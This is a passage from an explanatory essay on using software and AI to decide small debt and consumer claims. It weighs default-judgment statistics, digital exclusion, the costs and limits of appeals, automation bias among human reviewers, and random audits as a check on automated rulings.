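Another version of the objection is about dignity. A tenant may resent getting a program when a company gets a judge, even if the program is right. Briggs says that judges dispense equity and mercy as well as justice. A tenant with rent arrears needs mercy more than most companies do. More accurate software would not answer this objection. But courts do not always treat poorer people with much respect now. Dignity and Debt's *The Debt Collection Lab*, a page from a Princeton University project, argues that default rulings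 typically treat people as if they had no right to respect or redress.

A third version is that the law would receive less public attention. Judges who never see disputes over deposits and late fees will have fewer chances to notice that a rule is unfair, and influential people have little reason to complain about a system they never use. This could harm even people who have never had a case. The claim is hard to test, but Robodebt offers some support, since it continued after early defeats that happened out of public view.

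### Who is in the small cases

In the United States, companies filed at least 2 million debt lawsuits in 2022, and perhaps as many as 4.7 million, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2024), a non-profit that works with state courts. In the places it studied, 60% to 70% of the cases ended in a default ruling. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that about half of the cases in Utah, Minnesota and Michigan have historically been for less than $2,000.

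Debt collection lawsuits rose again in 2025. St. Louis County, Missouri, received almost twice as many as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Fewer than 4% of defendants have a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them do.

In Oregon, companies sued Black and Latino residents 30% more often than white residents, and those in the lowest-income neighbourhoods most of all. Income does not explain the whole gap. The Journalist's Resource summarises a paper in the Journal of Banking and Finance, which found that, after accounting for income, credit scores and overdue debt, Black and Hispanic borrowers were 52% more likely than white and Asian borrowers to have a debt judgment against them.

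Missing letters do not fully explain why so many people default. Debt Collection Lab's *California Debt Collection Lawsuits, Geography, Credit, and Race/Ethnicity* covers only cases in which the claimant had formally served the defendant, and 70% still ended in default. Court procedures may also matter. Some states require defendants to file a written answer, and pay a fee to file it, before they can take part. In Debt Collection Lab's *Debt Collection Lawsuit Tracker*, default rulings equal about 80% of the lawsuits filed in North Dakota between July 2022 and March 2025, but only 32% in Missouri. Courts may record results differently, and some cases were still open, but such a large gap suggests default is not just a result of poverty.

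England and Wales have a similar pattern. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counts 1.9 million county court claims in 2025 and 1.2 million judgments, 93% of them by default. Only 54,000 claims went to trial, or about one for every 21 default judgments. Only the claimant had a lawyer in 41% of defended claims in the last quarter, and only the defendant had one in 3%.

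McAteer (2025), who chairs Registry Trust, the non-profit that keeps the official register, found a strong link between an area's income deprivation and its number of these judgments, though equally deprived areas can differ a lot. He writes that about one person in 14 has a judgment against them. In the North East of England there is one judgment for every ten people. According to Registry Trust's *Annual Review 2025* (2025), 4.1 million judgments remain unpaid, more than a third of them for less than £500.

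Software that ruled on small, undefended debts would therefore rule mostly against people without lawyers, many of them poor, and mostly in favour of companies. Whether those people would be worse off depends on what the courts do for them now.

### Who answers online

England's Online Civil Money Claims service lets individuals and businesses make and answer claims online. According to the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation*, such services are meant to save time, effort and cost and so improve access to justice. Users generally like the service, but about 70% of defendants did not formally respond to the court, and fewer than half of cases were completed digitally.

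There was no evidence that results or speed differed by characteristics protected by equality law, such as ethnicity or disability. This is encouraging for people who took part but weaker evidence about those who never responded, because the court may know little more about them than a name and an address.

The wider programme of digital court reform had mixed results too. Frontier Economics' *Evaluation of HMCTS digital reform programme finds improvements for many* reports that the programme helped shorten cases, but that people with limited English or from ethnic minority backgrounds still faced barriers. Lawyers and other professionals used the online services heavily, especially where they had to. Jonas may use the website only once in his life, so he has less chance to learn it than a debt collector's staff, who can use it every day.

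Litigants can be digitally excluded even if they have internet access. The Civil Justice Council's *Digital Disadvantage* (2025) found no single definition of digital exclusion, but four common themes: availability, accessibility, acceptability and adaptability. A litigant might own a phone and still be unable to follow the form, or might think the court's message is a scam.

If software decides a case whenever the defendant fails to reply, defendants can lose because they cannot get online. They should at least be able to object by post, by phone or at a court counter. This would help people who want to object but cannot use the website, though probably not most of those who never respond. At the Dutch e-Court, 88% of defendants did not respond.

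### The case for cheap rulings

Supporters of automation can reply that human judges already fail to review poorer people's cases carefully. Connecticut requires companies that buy old debts to file documents proving them. When researchers checked 88 of these companies' lawsuits from 2021 and 2022, none met all the requirements, yet most had ended in a default ruling for the company. Software that did nothing but check every file for the required documents would have been an improvement for these defendants.

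Early results from Los Angeles support the same conclusion. Pew reports that human reviewers using AI made 53% fewer errors on debt claims and took 33% less time than reviewers without it. This is evidence for AI that assists a human, not for AI that rules alone. But it also shows that unaided human review can be poor, and people who worry about a second-class tier use that kind of review as their standard.

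Delay matters too. Small claims that reached trial in England between April and June 2026 had taken a median of 41 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Someone owed £400 in wages may need the money quickly more than they need a judge to decide the case.

Supporters can also point to the people who never go to court. Arbel (2025) writes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that individuals do not pursue most of their legal claims. Henderson blames the cost and trouble of pursuing them in *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland*. Even a small claims court takes time and effort, and a company's standard terms may require arbitration that costs three times what the claim is worth.

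Henderson proposes a private AI platform that both sides would choose to use. They would accept its known margin of error at the outset in exchange for a cheap and final result.

Suppose a shop owes Marta €300. She has a 90% chance of winning in court, but suing would cost her €260 in lost work and travel, which she could not recover even if she won. Her average gain would be €270 minus €260, or €10, so she does not sue. If an automated platform charges €10 and gives her only an 85% chance of winning, her average gain is €255 minus €10, or €245. She is much better off with the less accurate procedure because her realistic alternative is to get nothing.

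The weak point is that the other side must consent. If Marta will not sue, the shop keeps the €300 by refusing to use the platform. A company facing thousands of separate arbitrations, each with a fee, might agree, and Henderson argues that the platform would improve on some class actions and mass arbitrations. But for an isolated claim, the shop has little reason to agree unless it cares about its reputation or the law requires it to take part.

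### Help before the ruling

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims*, Tan, Paterson and Webb (2025) consider using AI earlier, to help people understand and pursue a claim. They cite an Australian survey in which 31% of consumers had not resolved their most recent problem, and most of these thought they probably never would. Marta could describe her problem to a language model in her own words and use it to find out what kind of claim she has and where to take it, and to get help with the forms. Older question-and-answer tools can do some of this, but only if she describes her problem in the way their designers expected.

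Marta cannot easily tell when the model is wrong. Lawyers can check a citation, but many consumers do not even know they have a claim. Tan and colleagues cite tests in which specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably out of date, but people without legal training are still the least able to catch whatever mistakes remain.

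Tan and colleagues do not conclude that consumers should go without help. They think a language model's imperfect help should be compared both with no help and with a simpler program that may be just as useful and more reliable. They also warn that informal procedures can hide how much law a person needs to know to win. A chatbot might get Marta's claim into court but leave her unprepared for the shop's defence.

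AI help could also have two tiers. Large law firms can pay for specialised legal tools or build their own, while smaller firms and community legal centres mostly rely on general chatbots. If the shop has better software and Marta has a free chatbot, an automated court could preserve much of the inequality that lawyers create now.

### More claims by people or by companies

Cheaper rulings would probably increase companies' claims more than individuals' claims, unless individuals also got help with the other obstacles to suing. A company with 100,000 unpaid bills of €60 already knows how to sue. It would leave most of those bills alone if each case cost it €70, but at €10 it could sue over all of them. An individual may have one such dispute every few years, and besides paying the fee she has to realise that she has a claim, find the evidence and give up an evening.

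Recent growth in claims has come largely from companies. The debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 and accounted for 23% of filings in the four American states with data. In Connecticut, the ten largest claimants brought 80% of debt cases in 2024, up from 64% in 2019. The English county court received a record 571,250 claims between April and June 2026. The Ministry of Justice thought private parking charges had probably caused the increase, and claims under £500 rose 21% in a year.

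It is unclear how much of this AI has caused. Researchers at America's National Center for State Courts suggested that AI was partly responsible for the rise in contract cases, which grew by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. But ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused most of the 2022 increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the centre, told The Journalist's Resource that courts have no real way to track who used AI to write a claim, but that she would be surprised if debt collection law firms did not use it for first drafts.

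Private arbitration could give companies a further advantage. In *Forced Robot Arbitration*, Horton (2024) argues that AI rulings are more likely to flourish in the arbitration that companies impose on their customers than in courts.

Courts could respond by making claims cheap to file but demanding more proof. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require debt claimants to provide documents showing they are suing the right person for the correct amount, and require courts to check those documents. Connecticut discovered that the checking is the important part, and software could do much of it.

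### Three ways to avoid two tiers

A government could offer machine rulings first to large companies with lawyers, which can test the software and would complain loudly about its mistakes. The American Arbitration Association did something similar by beginning with construction disputes. Influential people would then have a stake in the system, which would address the worry about attention. But success with companies may not carry over to poorer litigants. A construction firm submits contracts and dated invoices, whereas a tenant may have only a few blurred photographs and a text message. Poorer people would also wait longer for any benefit.

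Another option is to let everyone choose a human judge without paying a fee or giving reasons. This removes the €150 barrier and partly addresses the concern about dignity, because nobody has to accept a machine's ruling. But people who do not open their letters will not choose anything, so the machine would still decide the cases of many of the poorest defendants. A long queue for the judge would also affect people unequally. If Jonas owes Marta money, he can wait 41 weeks, but she may not be able to if she needs it for rent.

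Finally, the software's ruling could bind only the stronger party. In a dispute over a deposit, a property company would have to accept the ruling and could not use its money to wear the tenant down, while the tenant could reject it and go to a judge. However, it can be hard to define which party is stronger, since Marta's one-person workshop might be suing a wealthy customer. Companies also have a right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, so a government could not easily deny them a judge. They might also raise their prices to cover the cost of wrong rulings.

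A narrower version seems more promising for people who never respond. The software could refuse or reduce an undefended claim, but only a human could grant it, and a company that disagreed with a refusal could ask for a judge. The software would check the claim for missing documents and excessive fees even if the defendant did nothing. The objection is the cost of having a human look at every claim the software did not refuse, since English courts issued 1.1 million default rulings in 2025.

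## When a right of appeal corrects errors and when it does not

If no human checks undefended claims, a wrong automated ruling normally stands unless the loser challenges it. The share of errors that a right of appeal corrects then depends on two probabilities:

share of wrong rulings corrected = chance that a wrongly treated party appeals × chance that the appeal succeeds

In a hypothetical example, a program issues 10,000 rulings a year, and 5% of them are wrong. Of the 500 people who receive wrong rulings, 60 (12%) appeal. Judges allow 70% of these appeals, which corrects 42 of the 500 errors (8.4%) and leaves 458 uncorrected.

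Even if better judges decided all 60 appeals correctly, they would correct only 60 errors instead of 42. More appeals would help more. If half of the wrongly treated people appealed, judges no better than before would correct 175 errors. Michigan had a similar problem, since appeals there could have corrected at most about a tenth of the wrong fraud findings.

### What appeal statistics leave out

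A low number of appeals does not show that a program is accurate, though a government might cite it as evidence. Suppose a program makes 10,000 rulings and 500 are wrong. If 12% of the people affected by the errors appeal, along with 2% of the losers in the correct rulings, the court receives 250 appeals, and a minister could announce that 97.5% of rulings went unchallenged. Now suppose 2,000 of the rulings are wrong, but only 3% of the people affected by the errors appeal, while the rate among losers in the correct rulings stays at 2%. The court receives 220 appeals, fewer than before, although there are four times as many errors.

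The success rate is no better a guide. If judges reject all the unjustified appeals in the original example, they allow 42 out of 250, or 17%. Suppose a new fee then deters 180 of the 190 people with bad cases and nobody with a good one. The success rate rises to 60%, although the program is still wrong 5% of the time and judges still correct 42 errors.

Researchers face the same problem. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report an experiment with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, some of whom received an AI assistant for research and drafting. Their estimates imply that courts where about a fifth of the judges had the assistant and training to use it resolved 6.3% more cases, while appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. They take this as a sign that quality did not suffer.

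That is reasonable, but a better-written judgment might also discourage people from appealing a wrong result. Mehmood and colleagues cannot yet report how many of the rulings higher courts overturned, because appeals in Pakistan take years. They also had a language model compare unlabeled judgments from before and after the experiment. It rated the later judgment better 59% of the time for judges with the assistant and training, and 42% of the time for those without the assistant. This is encouraging about the judgments' quality, but it does not show whether the right party won.

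### Whether an appeal is worth the cost

Suppose a program orders Jonas to pay €200, and he has a 60% chance of overturning the ruling. Appealing would cost him €150 in fees and lost wages, which he would not get back. His average gain is 60% of €200, or €120, so appealing would lose him €30 on average. He is therefore better off paying, even though he probably does not owe the money. He would need a 75% chance of winning to break even.

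If the winner recovered the full €150, Jonas would gain €60 on average by appealing. But he would have to pay the €150 first, and if he lost, he would lose €350 in all. Someone with no savings might sensibly decide not to appeal.

A company with many similar cases has much more to gain from an appeal. Suppose the program rules that a phone company's €200 cancellation charge is invalid, and the company has billed 1,000 other customers for the same charge. If winning on appeal would let it keep those charges, a win is worth €200,000. Even with a 10% chance of winning and costs of €5,000, the company gains €15,000 on average by appealing.

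The company can also keep a case from reaching the judge by cancelling the charge of a customer who appeals and seems likely to win. The other 1,000 customers may never hear about it. The Australian government did something similar when it accepted its defeats over Robodebt instead of appealing.

A neutral program can end up favouring companies if they appeal more often than individuals. Suppose 250 of the 500 errors harm companies and 250 harm individuals. Companies appeal 60% of the errors against them, individuals appeal 12%, and both win 70% of those appeals. Judges correct 105 errors for companies and 21 for individuals, which leaves 145 errors against companies and 229 against individuals. If developers then used the appeal rulings to improve the program, five out of six corrections would train it to avoid errors that harm companies.

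### Do humans catch a machine's mistakes?

An appeal can also fail because the judge does not notice the error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

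The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two leading answers to questions the model was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not improve significantly when it was wrong.

Whether an appeal corrects an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and people who liked AI missed more errors. Judges know legal rules much better than these participants knew the rules of their task. But judges most need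 to catch misapplied rules, because software repeats those mistakes in other cases.

Studies of professionals making real decisions are more reassuring. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Wisconsin that gave a judge an algorithm's bail recommendations in a random half of about 1,900 cases. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, partly because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who did not need it.

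Dyevre's review of such studies found no sign that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations even declined over time.

Humans can also use an algorithm's advice well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 cases in which American social workers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. With access to a risk score, they made better choices, and hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse.

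These results may not carry over to appeals against automated rulings. Grimon and Mills point out that the Wisconsin trial involved only one judge, and the social workers in their own study discussed each case in teams of about five. In both studies the professionals had information the algorithm lacked, and it gave them a score or a recommendation rather than a finished ruling with reasons. An appeal judge who reads a persuasive ruling based on the same documents may be in a position closer to that of the radiologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the design of the appeal could make a large difference.

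As a precaution, Wu and Lin proposed that judges in Shanghai's courts form their own view before seeing the AI's. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this approach. Another precaution is to show the evidence without the AI's verdict. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this helped people when the AI was right and did not harm them when it was wrong, whereas more direct forms of assistance did.

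An appeal court could combine the two. The judge would first receive the documents, and perhaps the passages the software found relevant, and would see the software's reasons only after reaching a provisional decision. The court could not hide the result completely, because the judge would know that the person appealing had lost.

Courts should also avoid making it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer of the AI's answers if they had to supply the right one themselves. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they rejected fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. But if an appeal judge can uphold a ruling in one line and needs three pages to overturn it, a judge with a heavy workload will be more likely to uphold it. The court could require equally full reasons for either decision.

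### What makes an appeal real

An appeal needs several things to work:

- The notice arrives, and the court follows up if nothing shows that the loser received it.
- The reasons are understandable enough for Jonas to know which fact or rule to dispute.
- Appealing is free, at least for individuals.
- Enforcement stops until the judge has ruled, so that Jonas does not lose his rent money in the meantime.
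- The judge gives the case a fresh hearing.
- The judge has time to read the file.
- A successful appeal changes the system, which means that someone looks for other rulings with the same mistake and corrects them.

The table scores the main route to a human in each working scheme. A dash means the evidence is unclear. The Estonian robot judge and the English proposals are missing because nobody has specified how their appeals would work.

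| Scheme and route | Notice arrives | Clear reasons | Free | Enforcement stops | Fresh hearing | Time for the file | Defeats change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German payment order: objection | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only after the first order | Yes | – | Partly |
| Dutch e-Court: internal appeal | Partly | – | No | Partly | – | – | Yes, through the courts |
| British Columbia's tribunal: judicial review | Partly | Yes | No | – | No | – | Partly |
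| Chinese small claims: retrial | – | Partly | – | No | Only if the court agrees | – | – |
| American Arbitration Association: court challenge | Yes | Partly | No | – | No | – | – |
| Michigan's MiDAS: administrative law judge | No | No | Yes | Not always | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Australia's Robodebt: tribunal | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | Probably | No |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one failure can undo everything else, as it did in Michigan and Australia.

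The German objection does best, mainly because the debtor has to do so little to raise it. e-Court scores well in the last column only because state courts could block its awards.

Evidence is scarcest on how much time judges spend on appeals. Courts could easily publish the average time per appeal and how often the judge opens the original documents. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a judge reviewed a case carefully or just signed the decision.

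### Checks that do not depend on the loser

A random audit finds errors even if nobody complains. Suppose a court picks 400 of the program's 10,000 rulings at random and has judges decide those cases again. If 5% of the rulings are wrong, the judges will find about 20 errors, and the court can estimate that the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The court cannot get that estimate from appeals, however many there are.

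By itself, the audit corrects fewer errors than the 42 that judges corrected on appeal, but it becomes more valuable if the errors have a common cause. If 12 of the 20 errors the audit found come from one badly written rule, that rule has probably caused about 300 of the program's 500 errors. The court can then search for the rest of those 300 and correct them without waiting for anyone to appeal.

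The auditors should be independent of the office that runs the software and should publish their results, since the Australian department had little reason to publicize its own mistakes. They also need to contact the parties, because a file containing only the creditor's documents will not show that Jonas has already paid.

Software could help by flagging suspicious rulings, but it should not replace the random sample, because it may miss the errors that the first program made. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in America's main food benefit programme. Between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target when reviewers checked only the cases that an AI had flagged, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. That rose to between 25 and 27 when reviewers also carried out ordinary checks on unflagged cases. The simulation used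 assumed error rates, but the advantage of checking unflagged cases is likely to be real.

Human checks of undefended claims can prevent errors before the ruling. In the invented example, a check that caught half of the errors would prevent 250. If 70% of appeals succeeded, 71% of the wrongly treated people would have to appeal to correct the same number of errors.

The check has to be more than a formality, though. In a random sample of 92 requests for default rulings in Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had rejected none of them on those grounds. In their experiment, law students with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case rejected 73% of the seriously defective cases without AI and 82% with it. There were only 11 such cases, so the difference may be due to chance, but both groups did far better than the court.

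Giving the court's staff more time to review debt requests would not be very expensive. They review up to 30,000 requests a year at about four minutes each. Spending ten minutes on each would take up to 3,000 more hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time lawyers. The researchers estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong default rulings in debt cases each year.

Closer checking can also harm creditors. Students without AI wrongly found a disqualifying defect in 18% of the cases that had none, which in a real court would delay valid claims. With AI, this fell to 9%. Students with AI caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted them in cases that unaided students got right.

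### Would AI make appeals effective or swamp them?

If a chatbot can write an appeal in a minute, many more people may appeal. Vos reports that his colleagues find many AI-written arguments from people without lawyers better than what such people submitted before. He sees the growing number of cases as an improvement in access to justice, as long as the courts find ways to use AI to process them.

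Briggs worries more about whether the courts could handle the large number of cases he expects. He cites a study that found Brazilian judges already make an average of nine decisions per working day.

The invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose AI help raises the appeal rate from 12% to 40% among wrongly treated people and from 2% to 20% among people who rightly lost. The court then receives 200 justified appeals and 1,900 unjustified ones. If it hires enough judges to keep the success rate of justified appeals at 70%, they correct 140 errors instead of 42.

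If the court hires nobody, judges have about an eighth of the time for each appeal. If they then allow only 30% of the justified appeals, they still correct 60 errors, more than before. But hurried judges may also overturn correct rulings. If they do this in 3% of the unjustified appeals, they create 57 new errors, so the appeals reduce the total number of errors by only three.

AI help is therefore most useful if it makes appeals easier to decide as well as to write. A court could give losing parties a tool that prompts them to identify the factual error in the ruling and the evidence for it, then produces one page for the judge. The tool might also show Jonas that his evidence does not affect the result, which would spare him a pointless appeal. But if the tool were wrong, he might drop a good appeal, so he should be able to ignore its advice.

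Software could also grant the simplest appeals immediately, such as when a bank record confirms that Jonas has paid, and send all the others to a judge. The creditor could also ask for a judge, since the payment may have been for a different bill.

None of this would help people who do not know about the ruling. Even if 40% of the wrongly treated people appealed, the other 300 would still depend on audits and on checks before the ruling.
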